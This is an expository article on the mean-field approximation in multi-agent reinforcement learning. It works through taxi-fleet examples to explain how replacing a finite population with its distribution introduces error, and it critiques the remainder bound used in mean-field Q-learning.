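# Mean-field approximation in multi-agent reinforcement learning and its error on the original problem

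## What is the original problem, and why is it hard with many agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers, or agents, can learn by trial and error to act well in a shared environment. The agents may be taxis in a fleet, robots in a swarm, traders in a market or batteries on a power grid. The main obstacle is size, because the number of situations the agents can jointly be in grows exponentially with the number of agents. Methods that work for two or three agents stop working long before a thousand. One way around this is the mean-field approximation, which replaces the individual agents with a distribution, such as the share of taxis in each district of a town, and solves the resulting simpler problem. Because this problem differs from the original, its solutions carry an error when applied to a real fleet or swarm.

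### One agent

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a model of a single agent acting over time. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list its five components: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives the reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

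A policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing: for each state, a probability distribution over actions. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. The value function gives the expected discounted total that a policy earns from a given state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

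The action-value function, or Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same total when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

A reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Errors in the reward can grow by the same factor, so a model that is wrong by 0.01 about the reward at each step can be wrong by 1 about the value when $\gamma = 0.99$.

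Nobody has to add up infinite sums to find these values, because the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ follows the transition probabilities and $a'$ follows the policy in state $s'$. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. For a given policy exactly one function satisfies the equation. Replacing the average over $a'$ by a maximum gives the equation for $Q^*$, the Q-function of the best policy, and an agent that has $Q^*$ needs nothing else: in each state it takes the action with the highest entry.

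Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the pair the agent just tried slightly towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the best entry in the next state. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives two conditions for the table to converge to $Q^*$: the states and actions must be finite in number, and the agent must visit every pair infinitely often. The second condition is mild for one agent in a small world but becomes the main difficulty with many agents.

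### Many agents

With $N$ agents, each agent has its own local state in $S$ and its own action in $A$. The environment's state is the list of local states $\mathbf{s} = (s_1,\dots,s_N)$ in the joint state space $S^N$, and the agents choose a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_N)$ in $A^N$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers*, set up the cooperative problem this way, with one reward $r(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a})$ for the whole group and one transition law from joint states and actions to the next joint state. Formally, this is still a Markov decision process, so the value function, the Q-function and the Bellman equation carry over. The original problem is this process with a finite number of agents.

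What changes is the size of the table. Suppose each agent has only three local states and two actions:

| Agents | Joint states ($3^N$) | Joint actions ($2^N$) | Entries in the Q-table ($6^N$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 60,466,176 |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1,048,576 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ |

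The table for ten agents fits on a laptop, but twenty agents would need petabytes of storage, and a hundred would be infeasible. *Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* (2020) takes its title from this growth. Carmona and Laurière (2026) point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that the problem remains even if the state space stays fixed, because with $N$ agents and $k$ actions each, the table still has $|S|k^N$ entries. Replacing the table with a neural network saves memory, but the learner still has to explore joint actions to discover which combinations work, which can take much more data as $N$ grows.

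Simulating the original problem takes only modest computation. Working out every agent's effect on every other takes about $N^2$ operations per time step, or roughly a million for a thousand agents, so anyone with a simulator can run a given policy on the original problem and average the results. The computation needed to find the best policy grows much faster with $N$, at least when the problem has no special structure to exploit.

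If each agent learns alone, with its own small table, and treats the others as part of its environment, the transition probabilities it experiences shift whenever another agent changes its policy. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes that these probabilities are fixed, so it no longer applies. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) report in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent learning often fails for this reason, though Yang and Wang note that it sometimes performs surprisingly well in practice.

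### One goal or several

With a single reward for the whole group, the agents are cooperating, and one planner could in principle choose all their actions. "Best policy" then has its ordinary meaning, and the shortfall of any other policy is a plain number. Zhang and colleagues define this number, the suboptimality gap, as

$$V^{\pi^*}(\mathbf{s}_0) - V^{\pi}(\mathbf{s}_0),$$

the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in hand, both from the same starting state. The mean-field version of the cooperative problem goes by the name of mean-field control.

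In the competitive case, each agent $i$ has its own reward $r^i$, so the agents have separate interests but need not be enemies. An agent's return depends on what the others do, so no policy is best in isolation. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own value by changing its policy while the rest keep theirs. Yang and Wang illustrate this with two cars at a crossroads, each of which can yield or rush. If both rush, they crash. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one car rushes and the other yields, and the definition doesn't determine which to choose. Computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm, and adding agents makes it harder.

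A simplified model's error means lost reward in a cooperative problem, while in a competitive one the computed policies may leave some agent with a reason to deviate. Game theorists measure this incentive with an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) states the central result for mean-field games, the competitive counterpart of mean-field control. A solution of the infinite-population game is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the $N$-player game, with $\epsilon$ shrinking to zero as $N$ grows. The result does not give the size of $\epsilon$ for a fleet of fifty.

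### When the agents are interchangeable

Mean-field methods rely on the agents being interchangeable. In a town with three districts, for example, five taxis might be in (north, centre, centre, south, north), listed in order of their number plates. Shuffling the plates among the taxis could change the list to (centre, north, south, north, centre). If the taxis are alike and every driver follows the same instructions, the shuffle doesn't affect how long passengers wait or how much the fleet earns.

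Permutation invariance is the formal name for this property. Let $\sigma$ be any reordering of the agents. The problem is permutation invariant when

$$r(\sigma\mathbf{s},\sigma\mathbf{a}) = r(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\sigma\mathbf{s}' \mid \sigma\mathbf{s},\sigma\mathbf{a}) = P(\mathbf{s}' \mid \mathbf{s},\mathbf{a}),$$

so that relabelling the agents alters neither the reward nor the odds of what happens next. It is a real restriction, but a narrower one than it may look. A taxi with a flat battery does not break the symmetry, provided that the battery level is part of each taxi's local state. A dispatcher who pays a bonus for the taxi with one particular plate does break it.

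Under this symmetry, the list of who is where holds more than anyone needs. The useful part is the empirical distribution, the fraction of agents in each state:

$$M_{\mathbf{s}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_{s_i},$$

where $\delta_{s_i}$ puts all its weight on the state of agent $i$. For both lists of taxis it is 2/5 north, 2/5 centre and 1/5 south. Thirty different lists share that distribution, and the 243 joint states of the five taxis collapse into 21 distributions.

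*Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* proves that this collapse loses nothing when a central controller takes one action for all agents, like a central bank setting an interest rate. Reordering the agents then changes only the order of their states, and $Q^*$ stays the same. If a policy also ignores the agents' order, its Q-function depends only on the action and the empirical distribution of states.

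$Q^*$ does not depend on the labels because it is the limit of a sequence of Q-functions that don't depend on them. The sequence starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere, and each later one comes from applying the Bellman equation for the best policy to the one before. Each application adds a reward to an average, and neither depends on the labels, so the resulting Q-function doesn't either.

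The same reasoning works when every agent has its own action, but we must then count the agents in each pair of local state and action. For the hundred agents in the table above, this reduces 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ entries to about 97 million, which a computer can store.

Replacing interchangeable agents in a finite population with their empirical distribution introduces no approximation, though people sometimes speak as if this step caused the error. Counting the agents in each state discards only their names. If the local state is an exact position on a map, for instance, the distribution still contains every position, and therefore every distance between two taxis.

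Exact counting still becomes impractical with many agents, however. The number of possible counts grows like $N$ raised to the power $|S||A|-1$, which is polynomial in $N$ but steep. Even ten local states and five actions give nearly 10⁴⁰ possible counts with a hundred agents. If the local state is continuous, such as a position, there are infinitely many possible distributions. The problem therefore needs further simplification.

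### The mean-field shortcut

Most mean-field models replace the finite population with an infinite one, so that individual randomness averages out and one representative agent faces a smooth distribution. The idea comes from statistical physics. A simple model of a magnet, the Ising model, has a grid of spins that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Even a five-by-five grid has 2²⁵ configurations, about 34 million. Since Pierre Weiss in 1907, physicists have simplified such systems by treating each particle as if it responds to the average effect of the others. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, applied the method to players who optimise, and described its close connection with the physics of large particle systems. Laurière and colleagues credit them, together with Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, with introducing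 mean-field games. Players, unlike particles, make choices, and a lecture page from the Collège de France, *medium field games*, treats the classical physical theories as the special case in which the players have no choice and merely undergo their interactions. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea about a decade later. In 2018 Yang and colleagues built a version of Q-learning in which each agent responds to the average action of its neighbours, and tested it on the Ising model, among other problems.

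An infinite population is a fiction, and the fleet still has fifty taxis. Suppose someone computes a policy $\hat\pi$ in the mean-field model and hands it to them. Write $V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\pi)$ for the value of a policy in the mean-field model and $V_N(\pi)$ for its value in the original problem with $N$ agents. The difference between the two is the mean-field approximation error. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the original problem, and both models can evaluate both policies, then the suboptimality gap in the original problem splits into three parts:

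$$V_N(\pi^*) - V_N(\hat\pi) = \big[V_N(\pi^*) - V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\pi^*) - V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\hat\pi) - V_N(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket concerns only the mean-field model. It is at most zero if $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in that model, and small if a learning algorithm has come close to the best with finite data. The outer brackets are approximation errors, which more data or computing time in the mean-field model will not reduce. If each is at most $\epsilon$, a policy that is optimal in the mean-field model can still lose up to $2\epsilon$ in the original problem. A proof that an algorithm learns well in the mean-field model therefore bounds only the middle bracket, and we also need bounds on the outer brackets to know how well the policy does in the original problem.

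## How does a mean-field model summarise the other agents?

Researchers build a mean-field model in two steps. They first group joint states by their empirical distribution, which is exact for a permutation-invariant problem. They then replace the finite population with an infinite one, which introduces the approximation error.

### Grouping the joint states

If 30 agents each have five local states, there are $5^{30}$ joint states, about 9.3 × 10²⁰. The empirical distribution records only how many agents are in each state, which gives five counts that add up to 30. Each set of counts corresponds to one way of splitting a row of 30 dots into five possibly empty groups with four dividers, so there are $\binom{34}{4} = 46{,}376$ possible distributions.

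Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2022) prove in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality* that this reduction introduces no error when every agent has its own action. In their grouped problem, the state is the empirical distribution, and the action is the number of agents in each state that take each action. Relabelling the agents also relabels the private random shocks that move them, but the shocks all have the same distribution, so the probabilities of the next empirical distribution do not change.

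The grouped problem is thus also a Markov decision process, with the same optimal value as the original. It also has fewer actions. If each of the five states has six agents and each agent has two actions, there are about a billion joint actions but only $7^5 = 16{,}807$ headcounts.

Counting the agents in each state does not determine which agent should take which action. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2025) gives an example with two agents and two locations. At each step, each agent chooses where to be next, and they incur a penalty of 1/2 whenever they are in the same place. When they start together, they can separate in one step if one is assigned to leave and the other to stay. If both must follow the same randomised policy, the best one is to choose locations by fair coin toss until they are apart, then stay. With a discount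 factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, their expected discounted penalty after the starting step is about 0.41, compared with zero for the coordinated pair. Optimal control of identical agents can therefore require treating them differently, even though the grouping itself is exact.

### Letting the population become infinite

Giving all agents the same instructions works better when there are many of them, because their overall distribution is more predictable. If ten agents each toss a fair coin to choose between two places, they split evenly only about a quarter of the time. A million agents will nearly always come within a fifth of a percentage point of an even split. In an infinite population, exactly half go to each place, so the distribution of agents changes deterministically.

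This step makes the state space larger, although people often describe it as making the problem smaller. As Bayraktar and colleagues point out, the finite list of possible distributions becomes a continuum. In the example with five local states, the distribution can be any five non-negative fractions that add up to one, instead of one of 46,376 possibilities. In exchange, the planner no longer has to single out individual agents or keep track of the random events that affect each one separately. All agents use the same decision rule, which maps an agent's local state to a distribution over its actions.

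A family of theorems called propagation of chaos justifies the mean-field approximation. They show that agents that interact only through the population's distribution become statistically independent, which is what "chaos" means here, as their number $N$ grows. Carmona and Laurière state a version for discrete time. If the next state and the cost vary continuously with the distribution and the cost is bounded, then under any fixed policy the empirical distribution at each time and the expected discounted cost converge to their mean-field counterparts. Bayraktar and Kara add that a policy that is optimal for the infinite population becomes nearly optimal in the original problem once $N$ is large enough, but they don't specify how large.

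### The mean-field MDP

The result of both steps is a new decision process, the mean-field MDP. Its state is a distribution $\mu$ over local states, and its action is a decision rule $h$, where $h(a \mid s)$ is the fraction of agents in state $s$ that take action $a$. Suppose an agent in state $s$ that takes action $a$ earns $r(s,a,\mu)$ and moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,\mu)$. The next distribution is then

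$$\Phi(\mu,h)(s') = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} \mu(s)\,h(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\mu).$$

A fraction $\mu(s)$ of the population starts in $s$, a fraction $h(a \mid s)$ of those agents take action $a$, and a fraction $P(s' \mid s,a,\mu)$ of those end up in $s'$. The same weights give the average reward:

$$\bar r(\mu,h) = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} \mu(s)\,h(a \mid s)\,r(s,a,\mu).$$

The Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

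$$Q(\mu,h) = \bar r(\mu,h) + \gamma \max_{h'} Q\big(\Phi(\mu,h),h'\big).$$

The equation contains no expectation, because $\mu$ and $h$ fully determine the next distribution. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020) derive it in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, in a slightly more general form where rewards and transitions can also depend on how many agents take each action. They show that exactly one bounded function satisfies it. Applying the right-hand side to two candidate functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$, so there can't be two different solutions.

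### Two time steps with taxis

Consider a fleet of taxis in a town with two districts, the centre and the outskirts, and let $m$ be the share of the fleet in the centre. Taxis in the centre compete for passengers and earn $1-m$ each per time step, while taxis in the outskirts earn 0.2. A taxi can stay where it is or set off for the other district. Central traffic slows everyone down, so a taxi that sets off arrives within the time step with probability $1 - m/2$ and otherwise remains where it was. The average reward is

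$$m(1-m) + 0.2(1-m) = 0.36 - (m-0.4)^2,$$

which is highest when 40% of the fleet is in the centre.

Suppose 80% of the taxis start in the centre. The planner picks a rule and uses it twice. Under this rule, each taxi in the centre leaves with probability 1/2 and each taxi in the outskirts stays.

| Time | Share in centre | Chance of arriving | Share that leaves the centre | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
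| 0 | 0.800 | 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.240 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.72 | 0.56 × 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.202 | 0.334 |
| 2 | 0.358 | | | 0.358 |

At time 2 the fleet has slightly overshot the best share. The planner can do better by having each central taxi set off with probability 5/6 at time 0. Then 0.8 × 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.4 of the fleet leaves in one step, and 0.4 remains in the centre. If every taxi then stays put, the fleet earns 0.36 per step, a discounted total of 3.6 from time 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The Q-value of this rule at time 0 is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 3.6 = 3.44$. No rule beats it, since the reward at time 0 is 0.2 whatever the planner does, and no later reward can exceed 0.36.

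The same equation gives the Q-value of the original rule. That rule leads to a share of 0.56, and the planner can reach 0.4 from there in one more step, so the Q-value is $0.2 + 0.9 \times (0.3344 + 0.9 \times 3.6)$, or about 3.42.

If a real fleet of ten taxis follows the better rule and eight of them are in the centre, each central taxi leaves with probability 5/6 × 0.6 = 1/2. Four leave on average, as the mean-field model predicts, but exactly four leave only 27% of the time. Since the reward falls off on both sides of $m = 0.4$, the expected reward at the next step is 0.34 instead of 0.36. For a thousand taxis it is 0.3598. The differences from 0.36 are the mean-field approximation error over one step. The share $m$ fluctuates by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

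### Why the action is a whole decision rule

In a single-agent problem, an action is one choice, such as "set off". If the planner had to give all the central taxis the same order, the share in the centre after the first step would be either 0.8 or 0.32, so it could not be 0.4.

Fixing the fraction of the fleet that sets off isn't enough either, because the result depends on where those taxis start. Suppose 20% of the fleet sets off at time 0. The share in the centre rises to 0.92 if these are all the taxis in the outskirts, but falls to 0.68 if they are a quarter of the taxis in the centre. The planner therefore needs a decision rule, which specifies what taxis do in each local state.

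A joint distribution over states and actions, $\Theta(s,a) = \mu(s)h(a \mid s)$, can replace the shared decision rule $h$. Carmona and Laurière use it as the action in their mean-field MDP, and dividing it by $\mu(s)$ recovers the decision rule for every state that contains any agents. The two descriptions are equivalent in an infinite population. They differ with ten taxis, because the joint distribution fixes exactly how many taxis in each state take each action, while a shared decision rule produces those numbers only on average.

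The distribution must also be part of the state. A taxi's location in the centre doesn't tell us what it will earn, because its fares depend on how many other taxis are there. In *Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States*, Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2021) call the resulting difficulty time-inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best at the start may no longer look best later. They treat distributions as states and decision rules as actions, which restores the Bellman equation.

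### What the infinite population assumes

According to Carmona and Laurière, the mean-field limit requires that the agents be exchangeable (permutation invariant), that each have only a weak influence on any other, and that the population be large and regular enough for a propagation-of-chaos theorem to apply. In their finite model, an agent's next state depends on its own state and action, its private shock, any shock common to all agents, and the empirical distribution of states and actions. The other agents affect its next state only through that distribution.

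Any problem of this form, with one reward function for all agents, is permutation invariant, but not every permutation-invariant problem has this form. For example, a fleet of fifty taxis might earn a bonus of 1 whenever at least one of them is waiting outside the hospital. Relabelling the taxis doesn't change the bonus, and grouping handles it exactly because the controller can check whether the hospital's count is zero. But a single taxi can switch the whole bonus on or off. In an infinite population, one taxi and no taxis both amount to a share of zero, so a covered hospital is indistinguishable from an empty one.

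A Lipschitz constant makes "weak influence" precise. Gu and colleagues assume that an agent's transition probabilities change by at most a constant $L_P$ times the change in the distributions of states and actions, where each change is measured as a sum of absolute differences. Moving one agent changes the state distribution by at most $2/N$, so it changes another agent's transition probabilities by at most $2L_P/N$. In the taxi example, $L_P$ is 1/2, and moving one taxi in a fleet of a thousand changes every taxi's chance of arriving by 0.0005. Gu and colleagues make a similar assumption about rewards, but the hospital bonus violates it because the bonus's Lipschitz constant grows with the fleet. That constant is at least $N/2$, or 25 for a fleet of fifty.

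Permutation invariance also allows the agents' random outcomes to be correlated. Suppose a single coin toss sends a whole fleet of taxis to either the centre or the outskirts. The taxis are interchangeable, but adding more of them never makes their distribution predictable. The distribution becomes deterministic in the limit of many agents only if each agent's randomness is independent of the others'.

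### Shocks that hit everyone

Shared randomness from sources such as weather, fuel prices and power cuts is too common to rule out, so many mean-field models include it explicitly as common noise.

Suppose it rains with probability 1/2, and rain halves every taxi's chance of arriving. Under the planner's best rule from before, 40% of the fleet leaves the centre in dry weather and 20% in the rain. The next share in the centre is therefore 0.4 or 0.6, each with probability 1/2, whether the fleet has a thousand taxis or infinitely many. A planner who replaces the weather by its average would predict a share of 0.5 and a reward of 0.35. The true expected reward is the average of 0.36 and 0.32, or 0.34, so the prediction is 0.01 too high, and adding more taxis doesn't remove this error.

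The remedy is to put the expectation back into the Bellman equation. If $w$ is the common shock,

$$Q(\mu,h) = \bar r(\mu,h) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{h'} Q\big(\Phi(\mu,h,w),h'\big)\Big].$$

Carmona and Laurière illustrate this with a network of computers, each of which is either defended or undefended and either infected or susceptible. For each of these four combinations, the planner chooses the probability that a computer changes its protection. Random events that affect individual computers average out as the network grows, but a common shock to the intensity of attacks still shifts the share of computers in each combination. The computers are therefore independent of one another only given the history of the common shocks.

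Common noise can also come from an environment that all agents share. Cui and colleagues study many schedulers that send jobs to a few queues, where jobs that reach a full queue are lost. The queue lengths stay random however many schedulers there are. Cui and colleagues simplify the agents considerably by redrawing each scheduler's local state from a fixed distribution at every step, so only the queues evolve.

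Bayraktar and Kara note that, without common noise, an agent that knows the model, the shared policy and the initial distribution can compute every later distribution itself. With common noise, the agent must observe either the shocks or the distribution.

Too little common randomness can be a problem for a learner, though, because a deterministic distribution may settle at one point and provide no data about other distributions. Bayraktar and Kara therefore suggest that the agents randomise their exploration policy using a shared random signal. If each agent explored independently, the randomness would average out and the distribution would stay on its deterministic path.

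### Making the limit finite again

A computer can't tabulate a Q-function over a continuum of distributions and decision rules, so Bayraktar and colleagues approximate the limit by a finite problem. They divide the local states into bins, such as squares on a map, and let $L$ be the greatest distance between two points in one bin. They then allow only the distributions that a manageable number $n$ of agents could form over the bins. Five bins and $n = 10$ give 1,001 distributions. The planner rounds the population's actual distribution to the nearest allowed one and looks up its decision rule, which every agent then follows. In a second version, the planner observes only $n$ randomly chosen agents and uses their distribution instead.

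Bayraktar and colleagues prove that under either version the planner loses at most a constant times $L$ plus an error term, which is the largest rounding error in the first version and the expected sampling error in the second. Both theorems bound the loss only within the infinite-population problem, so bounding the full suboptimality gap also requires adding the two approximation errors from its split.

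Another of their theorems does apply to the original problem. It skips the infinite population and solves the grouped problem with $N$ agents on the bins. The resulting policy loses at most

$$\frac{4K_c}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-2\gamma K_f)}\,L,$$

where $K_c$ and $K_f$ are Lipschitz constants for the cost and for an agent's next state. The bound has no term for a mean-field error, because nobody has taken a limit. The price is that the number of grouped states still grows with $N$, and the controller again has to tell individual agents apart.

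All three theorems require $2\gamma K_f < 1$, which is a severe condition. If agents can stay where they are, two that do so remain the same distance apart, so $K_f$ is at least 1. The discount factor must then be below 1/2, which gives a reward ten steps away less than a thousandth of its full weight. Bayraktar and colleagues defend the condition with an example in which each agent's state grows by the population average at every step. The states double each step if all agents start at 1, but remain at 0 if all agents start there. With $\gamma \ge 1/2$, the difference in discounted cost between the two starts is infinite. However, the states in this example grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a fleet confined to one town needs such a low discount factor.

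### The fleet's interests and one taxi's

So far we have described mean-field control, in which a planner chooses a rule for the whole population and accounts for how that rule changes the distribution. In a mean-field game, each agent instead takes the future path of the distribution as given and chooses its best response to it. An equilibrium is a path that results when all agents play their best responses to it.

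The two formulations can give very different answers to the same problem. In the taxi example without rain, the planner wants 40% of the fleet in the centre. Central taxis then earn 0.6 and the others 0.2, so a self-interested driver in the outskirts would move to the centre. When 80% are in the centre, every taxi earns 0.2, so no driver gains by moving.

| | Mean-field control | Mean-field game |
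|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | One planner, for everyone | Each agent, for itself |
| The distribution | Responds to the chosen rule | A path each agent takes as given |
| Solution | The policy with the highest average value | A path that best responses reproduce |
| Taxis, starting with 80% in the centre | Move to 40%, worth 3.44 per taxi | Stay at 80%, worth 2.00 per taxi |

Even agents with a common goal have to agree on a policy. Bayraktar and Kara describe an infinite population with two states that incurs no penalty if it splits evenly between them or if it gathers entirely in state 0. Each outcome has its own optimal policy. If every agent picks one of the two policies at random, three quarters of the population end up in state 0, and every agent incurs a penalty of 1/4 at each step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 2.25, even though every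 agent is following an optimal policy.

Q-functions also differ between a planner's view and a single agent's view. The population-level Q-function, $Q(\mu,h)$, is the value to the whole population when everyone uses $h$ now. An agent-level Q-function, $Q(s,a,\mu)$, is the value to one agent of taking action $a$ while everyone else follows some fixed policy. Gu and colleagues call the population-level version an "integrated" Q-function to distinguish the two.

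Suppose the fleet has reached its best distribution, with 40% in the centre, and the policy is to stay put. For a taxi in the outskirts, staying is worth 0.2 per step, or 2.0 in total. Setting off once and staying put afterwards is worth $0.2 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2) = 4.88$, because the taxi arrives with probability 0.8 and a place in the centre is worth 6. These agent-level values are correct and favour setting off, but they are the same for every taxi in the outskirts. If all of them set off, the share in the centre jumps to 0.88 and the average reward falls from 0.36 to 0.13. The population-level Q-function instead favours staying, with a value of 3.60 compared with 3.39 for a mass departure.

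The next distribution, $\Phi(\mu,h)$, depends through $h$ on what everyone else is about to do. $Q(s,a,\mu)$ does not take $h$ as an input, so estimating it more accurately would not help. The agent-level values average out correctly under the policy they assume. If 40% of the taxis have a value of 6 and 60% have a value of 2, the average is 3.6, which is the true value of staying put. A planner can therefore evaluate a policy correctly with these values and still be misled when using them to improve it.

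## What does mean-field Q-learning leave out?

In mean-field Q-learning, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2018, each agent responds to its neighbours' average action. This simplifies the original problem but keeps the population finite. Unlike the mean-field MDP, the method averages actions and leaves the state as it is. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), agents observe the mean action in the original version and predict it in a later one.

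### Replacing the neighbours with their average

Let agent $j$ have $N^j$ neighbours, which may be the whole population or only the agents nearby. Its Q-function $Q^j(s,\mathbf{a})$ depends on the state and on everyone's actions. With the neighbours numbered from 1 to $N^j$, Yang and colleagues first write it as an average over pairs:

$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{Q^j(s,a^j,a^1) + \dots + Q^j(s,a^j,a^{N^j})}{N^j}.$$

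Each term contains the agent's own action and the action of one neighbour $k$. The equation is an assumption about the problem, since most Q-functions can't be written this way.

Mean-field Q-learning next uses one-hot encoding to turn actions into vectors that can be averaged. If the options are "stay" and "go", then $(1,0)$ stands for staying and $(0,1)$ for going. The mean action $\bar a^j$ is the average of the neighbours' vectors, so it gives the fraction of neighbours taking each action. When three of four neighbours go, it is $(0.25, 0.75)$. Each neighbour's action is the mean plus a deviation, $a^k = \bar a^j + \delta^k$, and the deviations add up to zero.

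A Taylor expansion around the mean action gives

$$Q^j(s,a^j,a^k) = Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \nabla Q^j \cdot \delta^k + \tfrac{1}{2}R^k, \qquad R^k = \delta^k \cdot \nabla^2 Q^j\, \delta^k.$$

The gradient is taken at $\bar a^j$, and the matrix of second derivatives at some point between $\bar a^j$ and $a^k$. Averaging over the neighbours removes the first-order term, because the gradient is the same for all of them and the deviations cancel. Only the remainders separate the full Q-function from its value at the mean action:

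$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) = \frac{R^1 + \dots + R^{N^j}}{2N^j}.$$

Dropping the right-hand side leaves the mean-field Q-function, $Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)$. If an agent has ten neighbours with five possible actions each, the 9.8 million combinations of neighbours' actions shrink to 1,001 averages. The state $s$ stays the same size, so a table over joint states would still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

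Learning then works much as in ordinary Q-learning. After each step, agent $j$ updates the entry for the state, its own action and the mean action:

$$Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \alpha\big[r^j + \gamma v^j(s')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $v^j(s')$ is the expected Q-value in the next state under the agents' current policies. A toy example in the 2018 paper has nine agents on a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges join up. Each agent points up or down and earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its four neighbours point the same way. Its table needs only ten entries, for two actions and five possible averages. If the entry for matching all four neighbours is 0.82 and the learning rate is 0.1, one more reward of 2 raises it to $0.82 + 0.1 \times (2 - 0.82) = 0.938$. Repeated updates take it to 2.

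Each agent's choice of action depends on the mean action, which in turn depends on every agent's choice. Yang and colleagues handle this circular dependence by having agents respond to the previous mean action, then computing a new mean and repeating. Each agent picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^j(s,a,\bar a^j)/T)$. Raising the temperature $T$ moves the agent from nearly always taking the action with the highest Q-value toward choosing all actions about equally often.

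Mean-field Q-learning also has an actor-critic version, in which a separate neural network, the actor, learns the policy. The mean-field Q-function is the critic, and training makes an action more likely when the critic gives it a high value.

### Is the dropped term small?

Yang and colleagues bound each $R^k$ by assuming that $Q^j$ is $M$-smooth, meaning that its gradient has Lipschitz constant $M$. The eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix then lie between $-M$ and $M$, so $|R^k|$ is at most $M$ times the squared length of $\delta^k$. That squared length is at most 2, the squared distance between two different one-hot vectors. Each $R^k$ therefore lies in $[-2M, 2M]$, and the whole dropped term is at most $M$ in size.

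This bound doesn't shrink as agents are added. A slightly sharper calculation makes the reason clear. The average squared length of the deviations is $1 - \sum_i \bar a_i^2$, where $\bar a_i$ is the fraction of neighbours taking action $i$, so the dropped term is at most

$$\frac{M}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_i \bar a_i^2\Big).$$

If the neighbours split evenly between two actions, this is $M/4$, however many neighbours there are. It is zero only when they all take the same action.

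Another reason the 2018 paper gives for ignoring the term is that the remainders behave like small fluctuations around zero, and tend to cancel when the neighbours are alike and interact locally. But remainders can lie in an interval that is symmetric around zero and still all have the same sign. Suppose a neighbour contributes $x^2$ to the Q-value, with $x = 1$ if it goes and $x = 0$ if it stays. When half the neighbours go, the true average is 1/2, but the value at the mean is $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$. Every $R^k$ equals $+1/2$, so the remainders don't cancel. Having identical neighbours doesn't help, because the same upward-curving function applies to each of them.

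*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, appeals instead to the law of large numbers, suggesting that individual actions get closer to the mean action in a large population. By that law, the average becomes more predictable as neighbours are added, but each neighbour still either stays or goes, and its action remains as far from the average as before. *Depthwise Convolution for Multi-Agent Communication with Enhanced Mean-Field Approximation* (2022) still repeats the $[-2M, 2M]$ bound and drops the remainder as a fluctuation.

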